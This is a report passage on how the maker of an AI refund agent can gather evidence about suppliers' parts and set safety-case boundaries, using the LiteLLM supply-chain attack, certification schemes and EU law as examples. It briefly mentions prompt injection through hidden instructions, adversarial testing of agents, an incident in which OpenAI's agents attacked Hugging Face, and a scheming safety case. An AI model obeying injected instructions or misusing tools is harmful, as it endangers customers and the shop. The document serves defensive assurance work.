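| Supplier's own statement | The translation company promises to delete emails after 30 days | Whether it does |
| Certificate or audit report | An auditor checked who could read stored emails from January to June | Translation errors, and anything that changed in July |
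| Outside evaluation of a supplier's part | The main model rarely obeys instructions hidden in text | Whether that holds with the maker's prompts and order records |
| Tests through the finished product | The agent proposed the right refund in 1,990 of 2,000 test cases | Why the other ten went wrong, and what suppliers do with the emails |
| Joint testing with access | The order server returned a stranger's record because its search ignored the order number | What happens after either company changes its software |

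This order works for checking whether refunds reach the right customer. For checking whether customer data leaks, an audit report would rank above tests run through the finished product.

The supplier's own statement is the weakest evidence, but the maker needs it because outsiders can't check some facts, such as how long a company keeps emails. A statement is stronger evidence if the maker gets it into the contract. The supplier then has a reason to check that it is true, since the maker may be able to claim damages if it isn't.

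Joint testing gives the strongest evidence but is the hardest to arrange. For example, the maker and the order server's operator could run 200 lookups for invented customers who share surnames. The maker would record what the harness asked for, and the operator would record how its search handled each request. When a wrong record came back, they could find out whether the harness sent a bad request or the search went wrong, whereas the maker alone would see only the wrong record. A small operator might agree to spend a day on this, but the main model's supplier probably wouldn't for one customer. OpenAI gave outside researchers six days of access to study its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but that followed a serious incident at OpenAI itself.

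### The LiteLLM attack

Certificates are the evidence a small maker is most likely to get, often as a badge on a supplier's website. A badge leaves out the most important details in an audit report, such as which system the auditor examined and which controls failed.

LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, a program that lets an application reach more than 100 models through one interface. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the company described itself on its website as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

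On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, then sent them to a web domain that imitated LiteLLM's. One version contained a file that ran whenever Python started. A researcher at FutureSearch (2026), the firm that first reported the attack to PyPI, found the malware because a bug in it caused a crash.

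In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. Attackers had published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March, and LiteLLM had not restricted its build system to a specific version. The system also kept long-lived publishing credentials where the scanner could read them. The attackers apparently used those credentials to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the normal release process. LiteLLM found no malicious code in the main copy of its source code.

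The accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads in that time. PyPI runs the registry, and its figures fit together better. It received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute window would have closed before anyone complained. People and automated systems also normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which comes to only 68,000 installations in 40 minutes but about 258,000 over the longer period. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations fetched whichever version was newest, which is consistent with 119,000 downloads over the longer period.

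The number of downloads doesn't show how many organisations lost secrets. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* puts the number affected at over 2,500, but it is an AI-written summary that doesn't explain the figure. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway, were unaffected. However, some developers who never chose LiteLLM could have received the malware because an agent framework or MCP server they used installed LiteLLM for them.

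Suppose the refund agent's harness had used the gateway and kept its payment key on the same computer. The thieves could then have issued refunds without going through the agent. The payment company's safety argument depends on only the harness being able to use that key. The attack would have made that condition false, even while the agent kept handling emails correctly. Unless the malware crashed the harness, an evaluator who tested the agent that afternoon would probably not have noticed the attack.

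### The dispute over Delve

Two days after the attack, TechCrunch reported that a start-up called Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. Delve sells software that automates preparation for security audits and was already facing accusations of fraud.

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the anonymous accuser, DeepDelver, as a former client. DeepDelver alleged that Delve had produced fake compliance reports and that its supposedly American auditors were fronts for foreign certification mills. The American Bazaar reports a more specific allegation, that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and test procedures before any independent review and the auditors merely approved them. If that were true, a report prepared this way would establish little more than a supplier's own statement, even though it carried an auditor's name.

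Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it said that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Its founders later called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

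The allegations are about how Delve treated its clients in general, so they don't establish whether LiteLLM's own certificates were sound. On 30 March, LiteLLM announced that it would recertify with Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors. It has since published an announcement titled *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Recertifying doesn't establish that the old certificates were unsound, because a company in LiteLLM's position would have good reason to get new ones even if the old ones were genuine.

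### Would sound certificates have covered the failure?

A SOC 2 security examination, done properly by independent auditors, can cover some of what went wrong at LiteLLM, including who can use the publishing credentials and how the company supervises its suppliers. A careful auditor might have objected to credentials that every build step could read, or to a scanner that could change without anyone reviewing it.

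An auditor could also have missed both. In a SOC 2 examination, the company chooses its controls and the auditor judges whether they meet general criteria, none of which specifically requires a company to use a fixed version of its scanner. The report also covers only the system the company describes. A report for customers of LiteLLM's hosted service could leave out the free package on PyPI, which the attackers replaced. A report on a period that ended in December could not contain evidence about a scanner that became malicious in March.

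An ISO 27001 certificate would have been even less relevant to the problem. It certifies that a company has a system for identifying and managing security risks, which an auditor can confirm without examining any particular release.

Sound certificates might have made the attack less likely, but a maker about to install the file at noon on 24 March couldn't have used them to check whether it was genuine. That check required evidence about the file itself. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version of each package and a checksum (a short code calculated from the package's contents). The installer then rejects anything that doesn't match. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, under which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old.

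The cooldown would have kept out both malicious versions. A lock file would have done so too, unless the maker updated it during those two and a half hours. A cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known vulnerabilities as well. The maker can use a cooldown or a lock file without the supplier's help, but only for software that the maker installs. The main model and the payment API run on their suppliers' computers, so the maker has no file to check.

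After the attack, LiteLLM provided better evidence of this kind. It compared its earlier releases with the public source code, published their checksums and began signing its Docker images so that users can confirm where an image came from. A signature wouldn't reveal a flaw that LiteLLM had included by mistake.

### What outside evaluations can confirm

An outside evaluation of a model can range from a few days of reading to months of attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes three ways outsiders can confirm a developer's own safety assessment.

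In replication testing, the outsiders run the developer's tests again, ideally with the same prompts and scoring on a nearly identical version of the model. This can expose mistakes in how the developer ran a test, or show that a result depends on small details of wording. Replication can be expensive. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so the outsiders can't expect to match every number.

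A methodology review examines whether the tests measure what the developer thinks they measure. For example, a test of knowledge about pathogens might measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The reviewers don't run the tests, so they can't catch errors that appear only during a run.

In a holistic review, outsiders examine the argument from the test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough. They look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case did. The Forum acknowledges that such a review relies on documents describing the intended design, which may differ from what the company runs. The review also covers only one point in time.

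Outsiders can choose their own methods, including attacks on a model's safeguards, instead of confirming the developer's work. This is more likely to reveal problems that the developer never thought to test for.

"Independently assessed" could describe any of these, so the refund agent's maker should ask which one took place and whether the assessors ran the model. Even the best answer would have limited value for refunds, because the Forum's report covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and leaves out general performance and compliance with regulations. A model could pass every assessment in the report and still miscopy account numbers. The Forum also notes that few organisations can do this work and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and they decide when to bring in outsiders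 and how much to show them.

The maker could have its own tests confirmed in the same way, by asking someone outside the company to rerun a sample of the 2,000 invented emails or to check whether the emails resemble what customers write. Either would cost far less than assessing the main model and would bear more directly on refunds.

### Certification schemes for AI and agents

Two newer schemes deal with AI specifically, and they put the underlying model on different sides of the boundary.

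ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor examines the organisation's policies, risk assessments and division of responsibilities, within a scope that the organisation defines. One of the standard's controls calls for a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. An auditor certifying the refund agent's maker would therefore ask how it chose the main model and what it does when the model goes wrong, but would not need to test the model. The certificate would resemble a carve-out report that covers the maker's supervision of its suppliers.

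A model company can get its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, as Anthropic did in January 2025. If the refund agent's maker and its model supplier were both certified, that would show that each company has a system for managing AI, but not that anybody had tested the agent.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance. As launched in 2025, it combines an audit of the maker's controls with technical tests of the agent, including attempts to make it produce harmful output or misuse its tools. The testers work through the finished agent, so they also test the underlying model's behaviour. The standard in effect carves out the model company's own controls, relying on the agent's maker to check its suppliers.

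For the refund agent, an AIUC-1 certificate would therefore be more informative than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, provided the tests included requests like those the shop receives. The shop should ask whether the testers used the real order server and payment API or substitutes. It should also ask which version of AIUC-1 the certificate covers, because the company behind the standard revises it often. An insurer has reason to want accurate tests because it pays when certified agents fail, but a company that promotes a certificate also benefits when more makers pass.

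### What EU law requires from suppliers

If the refund agent's maker sells it in the European Union, some suppliers may be legally required to give the maker information. These duties vary widely in what they cover and when they apply.

| Law | What it provides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation from suppliers of general-purpose models to companies that build on them | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
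| AI Act, Article 25(4) | A written agreement with suppliers of parts for high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for people harmed by a defective product or component | To products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| DORA | Contract terms, including audit rights, for financial firms that buy technology services | Since 17 January 2025 |

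### The AI Act

Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models GPT and Gemini, to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. An annex lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable uses, the maximum input size, the technical means needed to integrate the model, and information about the training data.

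For the refund agent, the maximum input size would show whether a long email fits, and the acceptable uses might rule out payments without human approval. The list doesn't include how often the model miscopies account numbers or the supplier's safety test results. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also document their evaluation results, but for the regulator rather than customers. Article 53 also protects trade secrets, and it exempts many open-source models from the duty to give customers the listed information.

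The article probably doesn't cover the agent's other suppliers. The order server and the payment API aren't models, and a model built only for translation may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. If the main model's supplier doesn't provide the documentation, the maker can complain to the EU's AI Office, but this is slow, and the supplier may withdraw the model within a year.

Suppliers that sign the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to filling in a standard documentation form. They also agree to answer requests from companies that build on their models for further information needed to understand those models, normally within 14 days. The maker could use this commitment to ask about copying errors, though the supplier may never have measured them.

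Signing the code is voluntary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption that a supplier complies with the Act, while following the code does not. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. A signature therefore shows what the supplier has promised to do, and the maker still has to look at the documents it receives.

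Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 25*) applies only to high-risk AI systems. It requires the provider of such a system to have a written agreement with each third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component. The agreement must specify the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access" and other help that will let the provider comply with the Act. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, stresses that the article applies to these suppliers as well as to the companies that operate high-risk systems.

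"Technical access" is the closest the Act comes to joint testing. The parties will negotiate how much access that means, and a small maker will negotiate from a weak position. The article also exempts tools and components, other than general-purpose models, that their developers publish under a free and open-source licence (myctrl.tools, *Article 25.4*). A maker that installed the free version of a gateway like LiteLLM would probably have no right to such an agreement.

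The refund agent almost certainly isn't a high-risk system, since the Act reserves that category for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and safety parts in regulated products. An agent that screened job applicants would be high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the Act available on EUR-Lex, postponed its rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, so older guides that give August 2026 for these duties are out of date.

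### The Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. Under it, a component can be a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system.

Suppose an agent controls the heating in people's homes and relies on another company's weather service. The service reports mild weather during a frost, the agent turns off the heating, and a pipe bursts. If the wrong data made the agent defective, the resident can claim the full loss from the agent's maker, the weather company, or both. Neither company can use a contract between them to avoid liability to the resident. The weather company has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design, for example because the maker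 used a regional forecast to control individual houses. A written assumption of use would make that defence easier to prove.

The directive would be much less useful in the refund agent's case. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a payment to the wrong person, or a breach of privacy by itself. The shop and its customers would have to rely on contracts, data protection law and other national rules.

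The directive also gives the maker no right to inspect a supplier beforehand, and its effect on evidence is indirect. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product defective if the company fails to do so. A maker that may have to pay for a supplier's mistake therefore has a strong reason to ask for evidence before anything goes wrong. It should also check who would ultimately bear the cost, because a maker can agree by contract not to recover the money from a small software supplier.

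### DORA

Banks already have much of the access that the refund agent's maker lacks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets terms for the contracts that banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms in the EU have with technology suppliers. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the firm and its regulators inspect and audit the supplier, either directly or through someone they appoint. The supplier must also report developments that could seriously affect the service, and the contract must allow the firm enough time to move to another supplier.

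DORA's supplementary rules let firms use suppliers' certificates and audit reports, but firms may not rely on these alone over time for critical or important functions. That limit is sensible in a case like LiteLLM's, where a bank that had only the certificates would have known little about how the company published its software.

DORA also requires some of the larger financial firms to have testers attack their live systems at least every three years, and the tests can include suppliers' systems. If a test for one firm could disrupt a supplier's other customers, several firms can arrange a shared test with the supplier. This spreads the cost, and cost is one of the main reasons a supplier would refuse to take part in a test for a single small customer.

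An audit of a model company wouldn't show which emails will fool its model, so a bank would also have to test for that.

The online shop isn't a financial firm, so DORA gives it no right to audit its supplier. But if a bank buys the refund agent to handle disputed card payments and treats that as an important function, the agent's maker must let the bank inspect its work. The bank will also want to know about the company that supplies the model. The maker would then have to ask its model supplier for terms it could never have obtained for the shop, and the supplier might agree because it wants to sell to banks too.

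## Which rule for drawing the boundary leaves the least risk untested?

A bank that buys the refund agent may have the right to inspect its maker, but someone still has to decide which suppliers' parts the safety case should cover. The table applies four system-boundary rules to the refund agent.

| Rule | What goes inside the boundary | What the safety case could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the maker owns | The harness, the prompts and the approval rule | The order server returns a stranger's record |
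| Whatever the applicant chooses to have assessed | Any selection, such as the harness and the main model | Any failure that the maker has assumed away |
| Whatever handles protected data | The harness, all five suppliers' parts and the staff who see customers' records | A wrong refund in which nobody mishandles data |
| Whatever can cause a hazard or fail to prevent it | All of these, plus anything else that affects refunds | Hazards that nobody listed |

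The hazard rule leaves the fewest gaps, provided the list of hazards is complete. The other three are easier to apply, and real schemes use all of them.

### Whatever the maker owns

CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, which the US cybersecurity agency wrote for other federal agencies, sets the boundary by ownership. An agency that adopts it invites outside researchers to look for security flaws in its systems and promises not to pursue legal action against those who follow the rules in good faith. The standard wording excludes flaws in vendors' systems, which researchers should report to the vendor under the vendor's own disclosure policy, "if any". The *Vulnerability disclosure policy* of the registry for .gov internet addresses has the same exclusion.

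The exclusion makes sense there, because an agency can't authorise outsiders to attack another company's computers. CISA lets an agency include a vendor's service if the vendor authorises the testing. But a rule about who can give permission is a poor guide to where a failure would do the most harm. If the refund agent's maker used this rule for a safety case, it would leave out the order server, where the $140 payment to a stranger begins.

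### Whatever the applicant chooses

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. The company that applies for a certificate defines the "target of evaluation", meaning what the evaluators will examine. Under *CC:2022* (2022), the target can be a whole product, part of a product, or several products together. One of the standard's examples is a database application without the remote software that people normally use with it.

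Evaluators do not examine anything outside the target. The applicant lists assumptions about what lies outside it, and the evaluators treat those assumptions as true. For example, an applicant may assume that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network, such as the internet. The standard's reasons for this include cost and the possibility that another evaluation has already covered some of the outside controls.

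Common Criteria has some protection against misleading choices. An applicant should not present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product, and evaluators may notice assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product. Groups of customers can also publish a "protection profile", a set of requirements for a type of product, and ask applicants to meet it. Even so, the refund agent's maker could assume that the order server always returns the right record, and the evaluators would then have no reason to test what happens when it doesn't.

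An older American scheme shows how buyers can overlook such limits. In the summer of 1995, the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave Windows NT 3.5 a C2 rating, which required features such as individual logins and a record of users' actions. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* says the NSA had finished evaluating NT as a standalone system but was still evaluating its networking functions. Microsoft's *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* says the company left some components out of the evaluation to save time, not because they would have failed. It also says that the rating applied to the software and that each site still had to certify its own installation.

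The test machines also differed from many of those in ordinary use. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the evaluators used two computers with disabled floppy drives. On a PC with a working drive, an intruder could start the machine from a floppy disk and read or delete protected files without running NT. A consultant had done this in front of dozens of people that spring.

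In June, a review for the Defense Information Systems Agency concluded that this weakness made NT unable to provide the required C2 features. The agency still planned to install NT on every system connected to a network of 6,500 nodes. Its chief information officer didn't know the review's conclusion, and told the reporter, "We look to NSA for authority on these matters." Some of the critics in the article worked for companies that sold protection against floppy disks, but the head of Microsoft's own certification team acknowledged that a smart user could get past NT's security.

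The NSA later evaluated the next major version, NT 4.0, with a network. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (December 1999) announced that it had earned a C2 rating in both networked and standalone use. The claim that NT got its rating only without a network is therefore true of version 3.5 but not of 4.0.

Later versions of Windows had Common Criteria certificates that also rested on assumptions. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes the protection profile that Microsoft used, which covers networks only if the whole network is under the same management and constraints. METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* quotes another passage, which assumes users who are "non-hostile and well-managed". The refund agent would meet neither condition, since five other organisations run parts of it and some customers are fraudsters.

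### Whatever handles protected data

FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, bases the boundary on agencies' data. Its *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to include everything likely to handle that data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This scope is very broad, because to "handle" information means to do anything with it, including receive or transmit it, and the rule covers employees and policies as well as software. New applicants on FedRAMP's newer certification route have had to follow the rule since July 2026, and it will apply more widely from 2027.

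In an earlier draft, FedRAMP described the rule as "a simple and reasonable test" to replace its former approach to boundaries. For comparison, the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *system boundary* as including every component that one official will authorise and excluding connected systems with a separate authorisation. Under that definition, an outside service can be excluded because it is authorised separately, whatever it does with the data.

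If the refund agent's maker applied FedRAMP's rule to its customers' data, the boundary would include all five suppliers' parts, because each receives emails, order records or account numbers. For each third-party service, a provider must document how it uses and configures the service, why it needs the service, and which measures reduce the possible effect on customer data. This requirement resembles a carve-out with written reasons, since the provider must document its use of the supplier's part but doesn't have to test that part.

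The data rule would work well for leaks but less well for wrong payments. Suppose the maker adds an exchange-rate service for foreign customers. The service receives no customer data, but a misplaced decimal point could turn a $14 refund into $140. A fraudster who lies about a broken lamp can also get money without anyone mishandling data. A broad reading of "integrity" might bring some of these cases under the rule, but the maker would have to argue for it each time.

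### Whatever can cause a hazard or fail to prevent it

Under the hazard rule, the maker starts from the harm, as engineers do in STPA, and includes every part that could cause it or fail to stop it. The rule therefore covers parts such as the screening model, which never sends money but can let a bad refund through. Clymer and colleagues define a similar boundary, the macrosystem, which includes whatever an AI needs to function and to be safe.

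Microsoft adopted a similar rule for security research in December 2025. Its bug bounty programme pays outsiders who report flaws, and used to have a separate scope for each product. Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) extends the programme to any critical flaw with a direct and demonstrable effect on the company's online services, whoever owns the code. One reason it gives is that flaws often emerge "at the seams where components interact".

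Open Source For You's *Microsoft Adds Open Source Projects To Bug Bounty Programme* (2026) reports that the programme's wider scope produced more than 300 reports that the earlier rules would have excluded. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* puts the awards for them at over $800,000, or about 4% of the $20 million that Microsoft paid out that year. The old boundary therefore left out flaws worth paying for, but we can't tell from these figures how many were in other organisations' code, because the new rule also added some of Microsoft's own services.

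### The hazard rule applied to the refund agent

The example below applies methods from STPA, the rules for software of unknown provenance, and the work of Clymer and colleagues. None of these sources analyses a refund agent, and nobody has tested this combination of methods.

The maker traces each of the agent's two hazards back to every part that could contribute. For each possible failure, it then asks how bad the result would be, whether it can examine the part, and whether the part can change without notice. The answers lead to one of four treatments:

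- **Test it inside the system** if the maker can examine the behaviour that matters and repeat the test after a change.
- **Carve it out with a tested assumption** if the maker can't examine the part itself but can state what the part must do and check that it does so.
- **Design as if it fails** if a failure would be serious and no affordable test could show that it is rare enough.
- **Leave it out with a reason** if the harm is negligible or another treatment already covers it.

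| Possible failure | How bad? | Can the maker examine it? | Can it change unannounced? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong payment** | | | | |
| Main model proposes a refund that nobody is owed | Up to $200 each time without review, and fraudsters can repeat a trick | Behaviour only | Yes | Design as if it fails |
| Translation model changes an order number or the meaning of an email | Up to $200 each time without review | Behaviour only | Yes | Test inside the system |
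| Order server returns another customer's record | A stranger gets the money | Only by looking up known orders | Yes | Design as if it fails |
| Order server returns a record with the right email address but the wrong account | A stranger gets the money, and the address check misses it | Only by looking up known orders | Yes | Carve out with a tested assumption |
| The order server's hosting company mixes up records | The same as the two rows above | No | Yes | Leave out, because those two rows cover it |
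| Payment API pays the wrong account or pays twice | The shop can't easily get the money back | With small refunds to the maker's own accounts | Less likely, if the contract requires notice | Carve out with a tested assumption |
| Screening model approves a bad refund | Perhaps nothing else stops it | Behaviour only | Yes | Test inside the system |
| Shop's staff approve a bad refund above $200 | The largest single losses | Yes, if the shop agrees | Yes, when staff change | Test inside the system |
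| **Leak of customer data** | | | | |
| Main model puts one customer's details in a reply to another | Usually one customer at a time | Behaviour only | Yes | Test inside the system |
| A model supplier exposes stored emails | Many customers at once | Only through documents and audit reports | Yes | Design as if it fails |
| Order server lets the maker's account read other shops' orders | Many customers at once | Yes, if the operator agrees | Yes | Test inside the system |
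| Payment company exposes account numbers | Many customers at once | Only through documents and audit reports | Less likely, if the contract requires notice | Carve out, with an audit report as the test |

The order server gets three treatments because it can fail in different ways. The maker can protect itself against a record with the wrong email address, but must rely on the operator to keep the right account number on each record. The boundary therefore divides the operator's part, as it divided Gemini in the safety case for RobotCorp.

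In case the main model fails, the maker could have the harness copy account numbers straight from the order record, so that the model never handles them. It could also limit unreviewed refunds to a total of $2,000 a day, which is then the most the shop could lose this way, even if one email fooled both the main model and the screening model. The maker should test those two models together.

Clymer and colleagues recommend setting a lower acceptable probability for more severe outcomes. By that standard, the system needs stronger protection against exposing stored emails than against issuing a single wrong refund. The harness could replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before it sends an email to any model. Ordinary code can find account numbers fairly reliably because they have a fixed format, but it will miss some names and personal details in free text, so some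 of the risk will remain.

### A fragment of the safety case

The part of the safety case about wrong records might read as follows, with invented dates and results:

> We claim that from 1 September to 30 November 2026, the refund agent will not pay a stranger because the order server returned another customer's record. We assume that the order server will sometimes return the wrong record, so before every payment the harness compares the sender's email address with the one on the record and blocks the payment if they differ. The harness copies the account number from the same record. We planted 300 wrong records, including 100 from customers with the sender's surname, and the harness blocked all 300 payments. Two programmers read the code and found no way to reach the payment API without passing the check. We did not examine the order server or the payment company's systems. We assume that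 the email address and account number on each record belong to the same customer, which we checked with 50 orders of our own, and that the payment company pays the account we name, which we checked with 20 small refunds to our own accounts. We repeat both checks every week. We did not consider the order server's hosting company separately, because any wrong record it causes reaches us through the order server. The claim does not cover refunds that a customer obtains by lying, refunds that the agent wrongly refuses, or data leaks. It expires on 30 November, or earlier if a weekly check fails or anyone changes the address check or the format of the order records. After that, a person approves every refund until we have repeated the tests.

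The evidence in this fragment varies in strength. If a part fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The 300 blocked payments therefore make a failure rate above 1% unlikely, and reading the code adds a good deal of confidence. By the same calculation, 50 correct records are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. The maker's own orders may also be tidier than those of real customers.

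The assumption about account numbers is therefore the weakest point. Weekly checks will add evidence for it slowly. The maker would learn more by asking the operator how account numbers get onto the records and what stops one customer's number from ending up on another customer's record.

Clymer and colleagues also recommend that reviewers read the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. A critic of this fragment might point out that couples sometimes share an email address, so the check would let the payment through if the order server returned the husband's record for the wife's email. The maker could plant such records in its next test, or add a comparison of order numbers.

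### Objections to the hazard rule

**The maker can usually stop tracing causes where a tested check catches the failure whatever its cause.** Otherwise it could go on forever, because the hosting company has suppliers too. The address check blocks a stranger's record whether the mistake came from the order server's operator, the hosting company or the company that made the hosting company's disks. FedRAMP limits its search differently, by including only what is "likely" to handle or affect the data.

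That answer is weaker for leaks, because no check can bring data back once a supplier has passed it on. The maker also has to look further when two suppliers might rely on the same base model or host and so fail together. Few users of LiteLLM, for example, would have listed the security scanner that attackers used to reach it. Keeping the payment key on a separate computer would have limited the damage even if nobody had foreseen that route. For the remaining risks, the maker can ask each supplier which other companies receive customer data and which base model it uses. This makes the search finite, but suppliers may refuse to answer.

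Wider tests take more work. The hazard rule requires the maker to consider every part that matters, but not to test them all equally. The maker can also reduce the number of runs needed by causing failures on purpose. If the order server returned a wrong record once in 10,000 lookups, the maker would need about three million lookups to see 300 wrong records, but only 300 runs if it planted them. Planted failures show how the agent responds to a wrong record, but not how often wrong records occur.

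Combinations of failures are harder to test. If each of the five suppliers' parts can either work or fail, there are 32 combinations, and each part can fail in several ways. The maker will have to choose a few to test, such as the main model and the screening model failing together. Safeguards also create ongoing work. If 5% of customers write from a different address from the one they ordered with, the address check will block 50 of every 1,000 genuine requests, and staff will have to deal with them.

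**Testing the whole agent makes failures harder to trace to one part.** When the agent pays the wrong refund, the result alone doesn't identify the cause. But a tester can replay the run and correct one output at a time if the harness saves everything that passes between the parts. If correcting the order record makes the refund come out right, the wrong record contributed to the failure. The tester should run each replay several times because the models' answers vary.

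Sometimes no single part is to blame for a failure. When the translation model dropped the quotation marks from a customer's email, a better translation would have prevented the duplicate refund, but so would a rule requiring the main model to check for earlier refunds. The maker can fix whichever is easier. The maker needs to assign blame mainly when it wants a supplier to pay for the loss, and in that case separate tests of each part are more useful.

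**Suppliers may refuse to allow testing.** OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers some risks from agents and MCP, but requires researchers who test MCP risks to comply with any third party's terms of service. Under CISA's template, an agency must leave a vendor's system out of its policy if the vendor won't authorise testing.

When a supplier refuses to allow some tests, the hazard remains, but the maker can still address it in other ways. If the order server's operator won't let the maker try to read other shops' orders, the maker can have the harness reject any record that carries another shop's name. It can also send a supplier less data or choose a different supplier. If none of these works, the maker should name the supplier in the safety case, record the refusal and state that it has accepted the risk without examining it. Microsoft can promise to do "whatever it takes" to get a flaw fixed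 in someone else's code, but a small maker has far less influence and may have no good option for stored emails.

None of these replies helps if the maker forgets a hazard. The refund agent's two hazards do not include a customer who is owed $140 and never gets it. A maker working only from those two might never test whether the translation model turns polite Portuguese complaints into messages that the main model ignores. A maker could also keep its list short on purpose and regain the freedom an applicant has under Common Criteria. So the shop should help write the list, much as customers write a protection profile, and ask its own customers what has gone wrong for them before.

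### When a narrower rule is better

The ownership rule suits frequent tests of the maker's own code. If a programmer changes the address check, the maker can test the harness with substitutes in minutes, without paying for model calls. The maker can save the wider tests for a new release. The rule also suits inviting outside researchers to attack the agent, because the maker can authorise attacks only on its own systems.

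Letting the applicant choose the boundary is often the only practical rule for a part with many uses. The supplier of an operating system or a language model can't list the hazards of every product its customers will build. But it can define what it tested and state its assumptions, which makes the results reusable and easy to compare, as with tests of a model alone. Each customer then has to check those assumptions against its own product, as the Defense Information Systems Agency could have done by asking whether its computers had working floppy drives.

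The data rule suits an authority that has to apply the same test to many services and cares mainly about one kind of harm. FedRAMP can't foresee every use agencies will make of a cloud service, but a provider can trace where the agencies' data goes, and an assessor can check the result. The refund agent's maker could use the data rule to test for leaks, because tracing a customer's email through the agent is easier than listing every way a refund can go wrong.
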